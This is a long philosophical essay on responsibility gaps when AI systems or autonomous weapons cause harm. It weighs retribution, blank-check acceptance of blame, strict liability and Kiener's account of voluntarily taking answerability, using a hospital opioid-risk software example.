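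Danaher calls this a retribution gap. In support of the first step, he cites experiments in which people punished those who broke a group's norms, even at a loss to themselves. He also cites work by the psychologists Carlsmith and Darley, who found that people tend to match a punishment to how blameworthy the offender is rather than to how well it would deter others. He thinks the law could fill a gap in compensation fairly easily, through strict liability or a public insurance fund, but that a retribution gap is harder to fill because this kind of punishment has to be deserved.

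A responsibility gap is probably not bad in itself. Danaher accepts that people who believe wrongdoers deserve to suffer have no complaint if there are no wrongdoers. Königs adds that it would be odd to wish for more blameworthy people just so that others could satisfy their desire to blame.

Danaher is more worried about what people will do when they cannot satisfy their desire to punish. They may punish a scapegoat, or lose trust in the courts and take the law into their own hands. Companies could also exploit this desire. He cites Kim and Hinds (2006), who found that people blamed a delivery robot more when it had more autonomy, and less when it explained its actions. A manufacturer that wanted to avoid blame might therefore prefer a robot that did not explain its actions.

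One proposal is to hold a company's senior managers responsible for its robots, as commanders are for their troops. Danaher thinks this could encourage caution, and would be fairer if managers knew the rule in advance. But he warns that it could discourage useful inventions, such as cars that reduce road deaths, and could lead to unjust punishment. His example is the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, who was executed for his troops' crimes in the Philippines during the Second World War, although communications had broken down and he was allegedly unaware of what they were doing.

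Anyone who volunteers to take the blame for an AI system faces a similar danger, because she is convenient to punish. If she does not deserve it, punishing her satisfies people's desire to see a guilty person suffer, even though she is not guilty.

Compensation and redesign would not satisfy the desire either, though a redesign could make the occasions for it rarer. An investigation might help by finding a culprit or persuading people that there was none, but it can find fault and still leave people dissatisfied. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, quotes the philosopher Philip Pettit on a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. The official inquiry found that the ferry company had been extremely sloppy, but the courts did not punish anyone in a way that seemed appropriate.

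### Respect for those harmed

Sparrow's main objection to autonomous weapons is that using them disrespects the enemy. In a passage Königs quotes, Sparrow argues that an army treats its enemies like vermin unless some person accepts responsibility for killing them, or others could at least hold someone responsible for it. His wording suggests that voluntarily accepting responsibility might be enough.

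Königs gives three replies:

- Showing respect matters much less than saving lives. If an army had to choose between giving up autonomous weapons as a sign of respect and saving one person, it should save the person.
- There are other ways to show respect. A government could build a monument to the people its weapons killed, and the best way to respect civilians is to do everything possible not to kill them, which might even require autonomous weapons.
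- It is only a convention that such weapons express disrespect, as Sparrow himself acknowledges, and people can change a convention that gets in the way of something useful.

Simpson and Müller similarly argue that conventions change. They note that hardly anyone now thinks it is disrespectful to kill soldiers with artillery rather than face to face, and they expect people to get used to killing by robots as well.

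These replies are good on the question of whether to ban the weapons, but weaker against the suggestion that someone should accept responsibility for using them. An army can use the safer weapon and still show respect by naming an officer who will answer for it. A widow does not learn from a monument why her husband died. And although the custom of apologising could have been different, refusing someone an apology is still insulting while the custom lasts.

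An investigation could show respect if the investigators took the family's questions seriously. Compensation could too, although payment without explanation may look like the price of a life. Redesigning the weapon to spare civilians would show more respect than either, but it would come too late for the people already killed.

### Is a gap bad by definition?

Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may exist but argues that they need not trouble anyone. Champagne thinks this is a contradiction. He argues that "responsibility gap" is a term like "calamity", which means something bad, and unlike "hurricane", which can refer to a storm far out at sea that causes no problems. On his view, anyone who admits that there is a gap has also admitted that there is a problem.

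Königs anticipated this in a footnote, where he writes that if the definition requires a gap to be a problem, then his view is simply that there are no gaps. Champagne says he would count this change as progress, but it would only be a change of wording. The two would still disagree about whether anything is lost when a careful person's machine does harm. The term may contribute to the confusion. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the present concept is defective and should be replaced by two more precise ones.

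Champagne's more substantial point is that people make robots, unlike hurricanes, and could choose not to. This is a good reason to expect the makers to answer for their robots, but it does not show that they are to blame whenever something goes wrong.

### Sparing people tragic choices

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some gaps are welcome. Suppose a doctor has two dying patients, aged 80 and 50, and can save only one. Whichever she chooses, she may always feel that she failed the other. Danaher calls a choice tragic when obligations conflict like this and meeting one does not cancel the other.

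The doctor could convince herself that the choice was easy, or make it and live with the guilt. She could also leave it to someone else, but then that person may suffer instead. Facebook's content moderators, for example, look at traumatic material so that other people don't have to. A machine could make the choice without suffering, at least if present machines have no feelings. But this relieves people of the burden only if nobody insists that a human take responsibility for what the machine chose.

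Danaher limits his argument to tragic choices and reliable systems, and warns that people who delegate too much may get worse at making moral decisions. One objection is that whoever hands over the choice is responsible for doing so. He replies that this decision can be blameless even if nobody could make the machine's choice with a clear conscience. Two farmers who ask an arbitrator to divide a field, for instance, do not make the division themselves.

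Another objection is that companies will use machines to hide choices that they should own up to. Danaher answers that before people delegate a choice, they should openly discuss whether it is really tragic and whether a machine should make it. If the machine then does serious harm that nobody expected, a social insurance fund could compensate the victims.

This is a good argument for sparing people guilt and blame, but a weaker one for excusing them from explaining their decisions. If a hospital has to justify using the machine openly, someone there has to give the justification, and a dead patient's family could reasonably ask to hear it.

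The argument also does not apply to the man whose doctor mistakenly refused him an opioid, because she did not face a tragic choice. He was at low risk, so she could have relieved his pain without neglecting any other duty.

### Was the risk fair?

Simpson and Müller think that philosophers who worry about responsibility gaps are asking the wrong question. What matters most about a dangerous technology is whether it distributes risk fairly. Their example is a population of 20 million people, each with a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying. A government could reduce the number of deaths in several ways:

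| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Sacrifice a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Help everyone unequally | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Sacrificing a minority saves more lives than halving everyone's risk, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as before, and they could reasonably object. The last policy makes everyone safer than before, so even those who gain less have reason to accept it.

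Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons can resemble the last policy. An army that uses them removes the risk to its own soldiers, while enemy civilians still face some. This is fair provided that the civilians are safer than they would be against an army of humans and the risk to them is as low as the technology allows.

If a hospital used software that prevented many overdoses but made cancer patients more likely than before to go without pain relief, the hospital would be sacrificing a minority. No one could make this fair by offering to take the blame.

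Fairness doesn't remove the need for responsible people either. Simpson and Müller want governments to decide how reliable a system must be, and to test and license it. Engineers who fail to meet the standard are to blame, and so are officials who fail to set one. Nobody is to blame if a bridge that meets a reasonable standard collapses in a once-in-300-years rainstorm. But the families of the people on it may still want someone to explain what the standard was and why it was reasonable.

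### Tests for an acceptance of accountability

An acceptance of accountability should meet these conditions:

1. It gives someone who can reduce the risk a stronger reason to do so before any harm occurs.
2. It gives the victim a person to question, who can explain what happened, acknowledge it, and see that any compensation or redesign follows.
3. It does not expose anyone to blame or punishment she does not deserve, or shield others who were at fault.
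4. It shows respect for the people at risk, both when someone decides to use the system and after it harms them.
5. It does not replace the judgement that the system is reliable enough to use and that its risks are fair.

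## Can a person make herself blameworthy by agreeing to it in advance?

Suppose a hospital's chief medical officer signs a statement before the hospital switches on its overdose software, accepting the blame for any harm that results from the software's advice, including harm that nobody could have predicted. Months later, a doctor follows a mistaken high-risk score and a patient spends weeks in pain. The statement gives the patient a specific person to hold accountable. But if the chief medical officer had good reason to approve the software, it is not obvious that she deserves blame just because she agreed to accept it.

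In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) propose such an agreement for autonomous weapons. A person of high military or political rank would accept, in advance, blame and punishment for whatever the weapons do, even if nothing except the agreement connects her to it. They call this "blank check" responsibility because, as with a blank check, it is clear who signed but not how much she will owe. They do not endorse such weapons, but they argue that Sparrow moved too quickly from the responsibility gap to a ban.

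### The blank check

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone must be responsible for every act of war.
2. A robot that cannot suffer cannot be responsible, because nobody can punish it.
3. The programmer is not responsible for what a truly autonomous robot decides to do, and it would be unfair simply to assign the responsibility to a commander.
4. But a person who understands the risks can freely agree to be responsible for what a robot does, even if she does not cause it.
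5. Someone senior can make this agreement before an army uses such robots.
6. So an army can use them without leaving a responsibility gap.

The first three premises come largely from Sparrow, and the fourth is new. Champagne and Tonkens support it by pointing out that people often connect things just by agreeing to. For example, only convention links the word "chair" to chairs. Champagne and Tonkens think people can link a commander to a robot's acts in much the same way.

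Agreeing in advance to take the blame does not seem to make a person blameworthy. If a village adopts the custom of blaming its oldest resident for droughts, the custom does not make her blameworthy. Her agreement would make the arrangement less cruel, but she still would not be blameworthy, because she has no effect on the weather.

Champagne and Tonkens accept that their proposal uses the same mechanism as scapegoating. But they argue that, unlike a scapegoat, whom a community picks arbitrarily, the commander agrees beforehand, knows the terms and gets the prestige of high office in return. They describe this as "vouching for" the robots. A forced signature would not count, and whoever forced her would arguably be responsible instead.

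She can also refuse. Champagne and Tonkens say that if nobody is willing to sign and accept responsibility, the army should not use the robots. They suggest asking serving officers whether they would sign, since a general refusal might stop the weapons' development. A cynic could reply that an army would punish one signatory after a massacre and then find another. Champagne and Tonkens expect fewer people to volunteer after each disaster, and add that the alternative may be an army that uses the robots with nobody responsible.

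They are less clear about when she agrees. In some passages she agrees as a condition of holding high office, and in others by choosing to deploy the robots.

### Blame without fault

Kiener thinks that people can be answerable for harm without being at fault, but that they cannot be blameworthy without being at fault. He argues, against Champagne and Tonkens, that the commander's signature cannot make her blameworthy. If she was not at fault, it is inappropriate to blame her even though she signed, and if she was at fault, she deserves blame whether or not she signed.

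He defines fault as doing something harmful or wrong, or failing to do something required, without a justification or an excuse. A commander who takes a reasonable risk has a justification, and one who could not have known a crucial fact has an excuse. The blank check is meant for these commanders, because if they were at fault there would be no responsibility gap to close.

Kiener supports the link between blame and fault by going through the main theories of blame. Some philosophers think that blaming someone means judging that she acted badly, a judgement that is false if she did not. Others think that blame is an emotion such as resentment, which is misplaced if nobody did wrong. T. M. Scanlon thinks that blame involves changing one's relationship with a person, for example by no longer treating her as a friend, because of something that damaged the relationship. An accident that was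 not her fault gives no reason for such a change. As Kiener puts it, people do not become fitting objects of hatred by declaring that they are worthy of it.

He extends the argument to punishment. Following the legal philosopher Antony Duff, he holds that a criminal conviction condemns the offender, which is part of what distinguishes punishment from other burdens, such as taxes. Punishing a commander who did nothing wrong would therefore condemn her for something she did not do.

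The same difficulty arises with praise. Champagne and Tonkens also want the commander to get credit for a robot's good deeds, though they admit this is less intuitive. Suppose a robot unexpectedly spares a wounded enemy while the commander is asleep. It would be strange to call her merciful for this, and just as strange to call her cruel if the robot had killed him.

The dilemma also applies to a doctor who signs a form accepting the blame for acting on an opaque score. After signing, she still does not know what the score is based on. If she had good reason to trust the score, the form does not make her blameworthy, and if she had no good reason, she was blameworthy already.

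But Kiener is too quick to call the signature redundant, because it can give a person new duties, and neglecting them would be a fault. A stranger reading by a swimming pool who doesn't notice a child in trouble may have done nothing wrong. If she had promised his parents to watch him, reading would be a serious failing. Similarly, a chief medical officer who agrees to review the software's errors every month, and then doesn't, is blameworthy for neglecting something that might not have been her job before.

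If she promises to do the reviews and then skips them, she is to blame for skipping them and perhaps for the harm they would have prevented. But if she does every review carefully and the software still harms someone, she has kept her promise, so having made it is no reason to blame her for that harm.

### Strict criminal liability

Perhaps a commander could instead accept strict criminal liability for what a robot does. In many countries a driver who breaks the speed limit is strictly liable even if her speedometer was wrong.

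Kiener gives three reasons why strict liability is a poor model here:

- Legislators mostly use it for minor offences, and a robot that shoots surrendering soldiers has done something that would be a war crime if a person did it.
- It usually puts the cost of a dangerous activity on those who gain most from it, but a commander uses the robots to protect her soldiers and serve her country.
- Most strict liability offences carry little stigma, and killing innocent people carries a great deal.

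These reasons rest on the worry that strict liability puts a heavy burden on people who have little control over whether they will bear it. Consent might help, since the commander could avoid the burden by not signing. Kiener replies with a second dilemma. If she has to sign when she takes the job, she decides once, without being able to foresee which harms she will be liable for, and after that she has no more control than anyone else under strict liability. If she can decide case by case, the arrangement is fairer because she has more control, but she may refuse, and then nobody is responsible and the gap remains.

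The objection that a refusal would leave a responsibility gap overlooks Champagne and Tonkens's rule that an army should not use the robots unless someone agrees in advance to accept responsibility for them. Under that rule, a refusal leaves no gap, because the robots are not used and kill no one. Similarly, when an airline captain rejects an unsafe aircraft, it does not take off without a captain.

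The rule works only if she is free to refuse, and in wartime she may not be. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The German High Command Trial* (1949) reproduces a judgment in which an American tribunal at Nuremberg observed that armies do not generally let officers resign during a war. A hospital employee who will lose her job if she doesn't sign has more freedom than such an officer, but perhaps not enough for the rule to work.

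Convicting the commander would be unfair even if she had freely chosen to take that risk, because she could not decide whether the robot would commit the crime. Convicting her of killing prisoners would publicly condemn her for something terrible that she had not done. The objection to strict liability for grave crimes therefore depends on the link between punishment and blame, and it is much weaker against a small fine for breaching safety rules.

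### What a senior officer can know

Champagne and Tonkens require the signatory to be both senior and well informed. The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, who think that people may accept responsibility for some unpredictable weapons, doubt that the same person will meet both requirements. Troops who know the weapon and the place may understand the risks better than a general, and details tend to disappear as reports move up the chain of command. The general may then be responsible only in name, because of her rank rather than anything she intended or decided. Taddeo and Blanchard regard the lack of information as a practical problem, which armies could in principle solve with better reporting.

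The Nuremberg tribunal noticed the same problem long before autonomous weapons. It found that a high commander in modern war cannot keep track of everything his subordinates do, and that German commanders often did not know things their own troops knew.

In a hospital, the chief medical officer may know how often the software is wrong, but not that a particular patient resembles those it typically gets wrong. The doctor at the bedside may notice this but have no power to withdraw the software. Champagne and Tonkens partly address this problem, since they would also let frontline soldiers declare whether they are willing to use the robots and share the responsibility. People with local knowledge could then object, though the army might still ignore them.

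Better reporting would not make the robots predictable either. The commander's consent can still be valid, because people can agree to a risk they know they do not fully understand, as patients do when they join a trial of a new drug.

### Patients, captains and parents

Champagne and Tonkens themselves rely on medical consent, arguing that when a patient gives informed consent, at least some of the responsibility passes to him. They have a point, because a patient who agrees to an operation and then suffers a complication the surgeon warned him about has no complaint if the surgeon operated properly.

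A patient who consents to surgery gives up his own complaint if a complication harms him. His consent can free the surgeon from blame, but it does not make the patient or anyone else blameworthy. A commander who agrees in advance to answer for an AI system's recommendations accepts blame for harm to other people, who have not agreed to anything.

A ship's captain is a better comparison, because she accepts responsibility for what other people do. Under the US Navy rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), a commanding officer's responsibility for her command is "absolute", with a few exceptions. Champagne and Tonkens say that others can blame her for her officers' actions because of her post, even if nobody can trace those actions to her.

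The Navy itself has interpreted the principle more narrowly. In the 1970s its chief, Admiral James Holloway, wrote to his commanding officers about a collision at sea. The captain was acquitted of all charges because the Navy could not prove that he had committed a crime, according to War on the Rocks. Holloway explained that absolute responsibility is "not a test for measuring" criminal responsibility, in a passage published by the U.S. Naval Institute.

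An officer who takes command of a ship accepts that she may be removed, which is a serious sanction but not a finding of guilt. *Navy relieves commander of destroyer USS Michael Murphy* (Roza and Slayton, 2026) reports that the Navy removed the ship's commander in September 2026 because of a "loss of confidence" and gave no further reason. The Navy uses this phrase for everything from accidents on board to personal misconduct, so the announcement does not reveal whether the commander was at fault.

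Champagne and Tonkens also appeal to the Nuremberg trials, where courts held commanders partly responsible for their troops' crimes. But the High Command tribunal said that rank alone does not make anyone a criminal: "There must be a personal dereliction." Otherwise, it said, the President of the United States would be guilty of every crime committed by American forces. A commander was guilty only if the act was directly traceable to him, or if he had supervised his troops so negligently that it amounted to acquiescence.

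The law today is similar. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross, "Command responsibility is not a type of strict liability." Commanders are criminally responsible if they knew or had reason to know about their subordinates' crimes and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or suppress them.

Finally, Champagne and Tonkens compare the commander to a parent. If a boy breaks a neighbour's window, his parents should apologise and pay for the glass. They may have this duty as parents even if they could not have prevented the damage. But they are to blame for the damage only if they brought him up badly or should have been watching him. They also had years to teach him not to throw stones, while a commander may have had no contact with her robots before the day they arrive.

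### Taking someone else's punishment

The parents can pay for the window, but they could not go to prison in their son's place. In *Do We Believe in Penal Substitution?* (1997), the philosopher David Lewis imagines an innocent friend offering to serve a burglar's prison sentence. The authorities would refuse, and if the friend somehow served the sentence in secret, they would still imprison the burglar when they found out.

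Lewis explains this by distinguishing punishment from debt. A friend can repay someone's debt because what matters is that the lender gets the money back, whereas someone who deserves punishment must suffer the loss himself. Imprisoning a burglar's friend would not reform the burglar, keep him off the streets or express disapproval of what he did.

However, few people mind if a friend pays an offender's fine, even though a large fine is meant as a punishment and can be as great a burden as a prison sentence. Lewis concludes that nearly everyone holds conflicting views about whether one person can take another's punishment. He thinks this conflict is some evidence that doing so occasionally makes sense, even if nobody can explain how.

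That might encourage Champagne and Tonkens, who have a commander take the punishment they think the robot should receive but cannot feel. But as Lewis notes, when a friend pays an offender's fine, the disgrace stays with the offender. Nobody thinks worse of the friend. So even where one person can take on another's penalty, they do not take on the blame.

Jailing innocent friends would not deter burglars, but threatening commanders might make them more careful with robots. That is a reason to threaten them, though it does not show that a careful commander deserves to suffer if a disaster happens anyway.

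In *A Consensual Theory of Punishment*, Nino tries to justify punishment without relying on desert. He argues that a person who voluntarily commits a crime, knowing that doing so removes her legal protection from punishment, consents to losing that protection. She need not want to be punished or expect to be caught. A gambler who is sure of winning still consents to pay if he loses. Punishment can protect society at the offender's expense, and he thinks her consent makes this fair.

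If Nino is right, a commander who signs a blank check, knowing that the law will hold her liable, may have consented to liability in a similar way. But Nino's offender consents by committing a crime, and a careful commander has not committed one. A legislature could make it a crime to have signed for a robot that later kills prisoners. Whether she was guilty would then depend on what the robot did after she signed.

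Even if this works, it would show only that the commander has no grounds for complaint if the state punishes her, just as the gambler has none about paying. It would not follow that anyone should resent her. Nino designed his theory to avoid relying on moral blameworthiness, so it cannot establish that she is blameworthy.

### Is she at fault for deploying it?

Champagne and Tonkens could stop relying on the signature and say that the commander is at fault for sending the robot into battle. As with Sparrow's bombing, this is a good reason to blame her if she knew of a serious risk and had a safer way to carry out the mission.

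But she would be just as much to blame if she had signed nothing, because her signature did not make the robot more dangerous or her reasons for using it worse. And if she had good evidence that the robot was less likely to kill prisoners than frightened human soldiers were, she may have been right to send it, even if it then killed some.

The signature records that she knew the robot could do harm that nobody had predicted, so she cannot later offer ignorance of that risk as an excuse. For philosophers who require only a general awareness of the danger, that may satisfy the epistemic condition. But she may still have been right to take the risk, in which case knowing about it does not make her blameworthy.

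Signing can be reckless in itself. Someone who accepts responsibility for whatever a robot does, without asking what it is likely to do, is careless, much like someone who gives a stranger a blank cheque. If her signature allows the army to use the robot, she is blameworthy for giving it. This is awkward for the proposal, because the people who deserve blame are those who sign carelessly, while an army should accept signatures only from people who ask for test results, set limits on the mission and refuse if they are not satisfied. There is less to blame these signatories for the more carefully they do this.

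### What the signature can still do

An agreement that cannot create blame may still be useful. Someone who will lose her career if a system does serious harm has a reason to examine the system closely before she approves it. The sanction does not depend on proof of carelessness, so she cannot count on escaping it if investigators find none.

The threat of punishment has to be credible, though. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and the Pentagon punished none of the personnel involved. An officer who expects to be treated the same way has little to fear from signing a statement that accepts responsibility in advance.

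A credible threat can also make people too cautious. If the chief medical officer accepts the blame for overdoses but not for untreated pain, she may prefer software that refuses opioids to almost everyone. More patients would spend weeks in needless pain, and she would not be blamed for it. She should be liable for both kinds of mistake, or the agreement could make the software worse.

A person can also take on a duty to pay by agreeing to it in advance. A builder who guarantees a roof for ten years must repair it if it leaks, even if the leak is nobody's fault. The owner can hold him to that promise without thinking he did anything wrong. A hospital or an army could guarantee compensation on the same terms. This would make less sense for an individual officer, who could rarely afford to pay for the deaths a weapon might cause.

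The job can also come with conditions. A commander may agree to step down if her robots kill prisoners, just as a football manager knows that he may lose his job after a bad season, even if half the team was injured. Those who dismiss her should be careful not to imply that she was at fault, because people tend to assume it.

None of these things is moral blame. The agreement leads to blame only if she neglects a duty she took on by signing, or was careless in signing at all. But the agreement gives the victims someone to approach, chosen before anyone had a reason to avoid the role. The patient who spent weeks in pain could ask the chief medical officer why she approved the software, what she knew about its mistakes and whether the hospital will keep using it.

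## Can a person make herself answerable without being at fault?

The chief medical officer agreed to answer for the software before anyone used it. Suppose another hospital starts using the same software, but nobody there agrees to answer for it. A doctor relies on a mistaken score, through no fault of her own, and her patient spends weeks in pain. Afterwards she visits him and says she will answer for what happened.

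Kiener thinks she has changed what she owes the patient, though she may seem only to be showing him kindness. On Kiener's account, people have a normative power to make themselves answerable for harm just by communicating the intention to do so, much as they take on an obligation by promising. Before the visit, she might have explained the refusal out of sympathy. Now she owes him an explanation, and perhaps also an apology and some effort to prevent a repeat. If she ignores his calls, she wrongs him. He can release her by telling her he has heard enough.

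None of this makes her a fitting target of blame, so Kiener's objection to blank checks does not apply. Unlike a commander who signs a blank check, she can also take responsibility after the harm. She doesn't need to make a formal statement, and in an informal setting an apology may be enough.

Kiener assumes for the sake of this argument that nobody is already answerable, whereas his later account of strict moral answerability implies that the doctor is. The two views are compatible, but on the later one the power to take responsibility has a different use. If dozens of people are already answerable, someone who takes responsibility gives the patient one main person to ask. Kiener suggests calling this a transfer of responsibility, which is a poor choice of word if it implies that everyone else can stop answering.

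### The argument from promising

Kiener's main argument borrows from the philosopher David Owens's account of why promises bind. If a friend promises to drive Ann to the airport, Ann gains some control over what he is obliged to do, because she can hold him to the promise or release him from it. Owens thinks people have what he calls an authority interest in having this kind of control. Such control can, for example, reduce an imbalance of power between two people. Ann's friend also has an interest in being able to give her that control if he wishes. According to Owens, the power to promise exists because it serves these interests.

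Kiener applies the same reasoning to harm:

1. People can bind themselves by promising because this serves the interests of those who receive promises and those who make them.
2. People who suffer harm have an interest in someone owing them an answer, and in deciding whether to insist on it. Kiener calls this an answerability interest.
3. If an AI system causes harm and there is a responsibility gap, nobody owes them an answer.
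4. Some of the people involved with the system have an interest in being able to meet this need.
5. Only a power to make oneself answerable can serve these interests.
6. So if the interests behind promising are enough to explain that power, these interests are enough to explain this one.

The second step is the least familiar. It raises the question of why a patient who gets an explanation should care whether the doctor owed it to him. Kiener answers that an obligation marks the harm as a matter between people, rather than a misfortune for an insurance company to handle. Control over the obligation also gives the patient an active part in what happens next. This seems right, because a patient who is entitled to a call back is in a stronger position than one who can only hope for one.

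It is less clear that an interest in having a power shows that the power exists. Debtors would benefit from being able to cancel their debts at will, but they cannot. Kiener himself points out that he has no duty to paint his neighbour's house, however much the neighbour would like him to have one. But these powers would take something from a lender or impose work on Kiener. When the doctor makes herself answerable, the burden falls on her and the patient can decline her offer, so it is hard to see who would have a complaint.

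### The contractualist argument

Kiener's second argument uses this absence of complaints and does not depend on Owens. T. M. Scanlon holds that a moral principle is correct if no one could reasonably reject it as a basis for general agreement. Gary Watson argued that no one could reasonably reject a principle that gives people the power to promise, since everyone needs to coordinate with others and rely on them. Kiener thinks the same is true of a principle that lets people make themselves answerable. Someone could reasonably reject a version that exposed blameless people to blame or let complete strangers claim responsibility for a harm, but Kiener's version does neither.

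A junior doctor might still object that her superiors will press her to take responsibility in their place. A forced agreement should not count, just as a forced signature on a blank check should not, but a consultant can pressure a junior colleague without threatening her.

One could also ask why the doctor needs a new power to take responsibility when she could simply promise to explain her decision, visit the patient again and report the software's mistake. Kiener would reply that she could not promise a genuine apology, because apologising for something involves admitting responsibility for it. If she is not responsible, she can only express regret. The power is supposed to make her apology fitting.

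But answerability is an obligation, and it is unclear how taking one on today could make her responsible for something she did last month. The patient may not need that, though. He may want her to acknowledge that she refused him the drug, that the refusal was a mistake and that he suffered for it. She can truthfully say all this whether or not she has a special power to make herself responsible for a past act. So even someone who doubts that the power exists can accept that a promise to answer would give the patient most of what he wants.

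### Who can take responsibility

Kiener limits the power to people involved in developing or using the system. A stranger who reads about the patient in a newspaper cannot make herself answerable for his pain. She has nothing to tell him, and he might find her offer insulting or suspect she wants to distract him from the people who should answer. Involvement only puts a person in a position to take responsibility. If it made her responsible by itself, there would be no gap to close.

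Kiener compares the people involved by proximity, which is how close a person's conduct was to the harm in time or space, and relevance, which is how important her contribution was. The doctor was closest to the patient, but the engineers who decided what counts as a high score may have made a more important contribution, especially if she used the software exactly as they intended. The more proximity and relevance a person has, the more valuable it is for her to take responsibility.

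The two measures can favour different people, and Kiener does not rank one above the other. That may not matter much in practice, because the patient can learn from the doctor why she trusted the score and from the engineers why they set the threshold where they did.

Kiener's restriction resembles an earlier one in David Enoch's *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* (2011). Enoch thinks people can take responsibility only for what falls in the "penumbra" of their agency, meaning its unclear edges. A father might take responsibility for what his child did, but not for the movements of the planets. Kiener finds the idea of a penumbra vague. He requires involvement for a different reason, which is that only people who were involved can give victims a response that means something to them.

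This reason covers two abilities that don't always go together: explaining a mistake and apologising for it. An outside investigator may be able to explain the mistake better than anyone at the hospital, but she cannot apologise for it because she had no part in it. The clerk who scheduled the patient's appointment was involved in a small way but can explain almost nothing. The patient may need both the investigator's findings and someone from the hospital who will acknowledge that they describe what the hospital did.

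Someone might also take responsibility to protect a colleague or an employer. Suppose the software company knew that its scores were often wrong about cancer patients and hid this from hospitals. The doctor's offer to answer should not stop anyone from investigating the company. It would not excuse the company either, because one person's answerability does not reduce another's.

### Would she owe an answer anyway?

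The patient has a strong interest in finding out what happened, and the doctor could easily tell him what she knows. Perhaps that alone gives her a duty to explain, in which case her offer adds nothing.

Kiener replies that the duty to help people in need does not usually give any one of them a right to help from a particular person. I may have a duty to give to charity, but no charity can demand my money. The patient's needs also cannot oblige the doctor to apologise for something she is not responsible for. And even if she already has a duty to explain, taking responsibility can make that duty more definite and more stringent. Kiener compares this to promising to help a friend who is moving house and has helped you in the past. You should help him anyway, but if you promise to, he can rely on you in a way that he couldn't before.

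The first reply works better for strangers than for doctors. Patients can ordinarily expect the doctor who refused them treatment to explain why, whether or not she volunteers. The power to make oneself answerable probably matters more for people who have no such relationship with the patient, such as an engineer at the software company.

But since the power is optional, perhaps no one will use it. Kiener accepts this and allows that the gap may narrow rather than close. He suggests making answerability a condition of certain jobs, which is Champagne and Tonkens's idea with a lighter burden. He thinks his version avoids the objections to strict criminal liability, because answering for a harm means taking part in a moral conversation rather than facing punishment.

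A hospital could adopt a rule like the one for blank checks and leave the software off until somebody suitable has agreed to answer for it. There would then probably be someone to ask, but she could still leave her job or refuse to talk. The rule also would not narrow any culpability gap.

### An explanation that nobody has

Opaque software causes a further difficulty. Philosophers generally accept that a person can be obliged to do only what she is able to do. If nobody can find out why the software rated the patient as high risk, nobody can owe him that explanation, and the doctor cannot take on that obligation by volunteering.

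She can still explain to him why she relied on the score, including what she knew about the software's accuracy, whether she had heard that it misjudges certain patients, what else she checked, and why she thought a score without reasons was good enough to act on. She needs to understand her own decision, not how the software works. The manager who bought the software can likewise explain what evidence he looked at and what alternatives he considered.

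Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar distinction but is less hopeful about what a person can still answer for. If no one can understand how a system produced a result, a human intermediary cannot justify it. At best, she can explain the intentions behind the system's use, or how other people used it.

This seems a little too pessimistic. The doctor can offer evidence as well as intentions. A farmer who brings in the hay because of a reliable forecast of rain can justify doing so without knowing any meteorology, even if the day turns out dry. If the software had a good record with patients like this one, the doctor can defend her decision in the same way. But she cannot tell the patient what it was about him that led to the high score. If he suspects that it was his race, or an old prescription that someone recorded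 wrongly, the software's record will not show whether he is right.

The philosopher Trystan Goetze takes a stricter view in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA. He thinks the people who build and use a system should be available to explain its decisions, and should replace it if its decision-making cannot be explained. This would prevent anyone from promising explanations that do not exist, but it would also mean giving up some systems that are more accurate than the people who would replace them.

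Someone who agrees in advance to answer for an opaque system can at least prepare by asking for its error rates and keeping a record of each score and why the doctor followed or rejected it. If she keeps no record and a patient later asks about a decision, the software's opacity does not excuse her silence.

### Breaking a vase

Several philosophers think that people in the doctor's position are not simply free to refuse responsibility, although taking it has so far looked like an optional act of generosity.

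Wolf (2001), in *The Moral of Moral Luck*, imagines two truck drivers who both neglected to have their brakes checked, which makes an accident 10% more likely. The first driver hits and kills a child who runs in front of his truck. The second gets home safely, reads about the accident the next morning and has his brakes repaired. Wolf thinks the drivers are equally at fault and equally blameworthy. But if the first driver reacted as calmly as the second, people would be appalled.

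He might say, truthfully, that thousands of people are just as careless every day and that he is no worse than they are. But he is detached, as though the child's death had little to do with him, and this disturbs Wolf. He lacks a virtue that has no name. It involves being willing to be held accountable for what one does, with "what one does" understood broadly. A woman with this virtue offers to pay for a vase she broke even if it is unclear whether she was at fault. An agency head with this virtue may offer to take the blame for harm that results from the agency's practices.

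Wolf gives two reasons for thinking this is a virtue. It resembles generosity, because the person gives more than justice requires. It also shows she accepts that she lives among other people and affects them in ways she cannot fully control. The second reason explains why people expect an offer from whoever broke the vase and would be slightly puzzled if a bystander made one, even though the bystander would be just as generous.

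A doctor who tells her patient that the software made the mistake and that she did nothing wrong may be like the detached driver. Everything she says could be true, and the patient could still reasonably feel that something was missing. Wolf's drivers were negligent, but Wolf also applies her view to people who were not at fault.

She thinks that taking responsibility, like other virtues, is a matter of the right amount, and that it is not always better to take more responsibility for harms that are further from one's control. Like Kiener, she ties blame to fault, so an agency head who offers to take the blame may be gracious but does not become blameworthy.

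Wolf also says that other people should not react to the unlucky driver as he reacts to himself. His friends should try to console him and point out how small his fault was, even though it would be disturbing if he needed no consoling. The same could apply in hospitals, where a doctor's colleagues can be glad that she is willing to answer to the patient without agreeing that she did something terrible.

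### A duty to take responsibility

Enoch thinks that taking responsibility is sometimes a duty. If it were only a virtue, the patient could admire the doctor for it but could not demand it. His examples include taking responsibility for the actions of one's child or country, and for the unforeseen results of one's own actions. A father may correctly say that he did not commit his daughter's crime, but Enoch thinks there would be something wrong with him if he said only that. Although the father is not responsible for the crime, he has a duty to make himself responsible for it. Once he does, he has further duties, such as apologising and trying to put things right.

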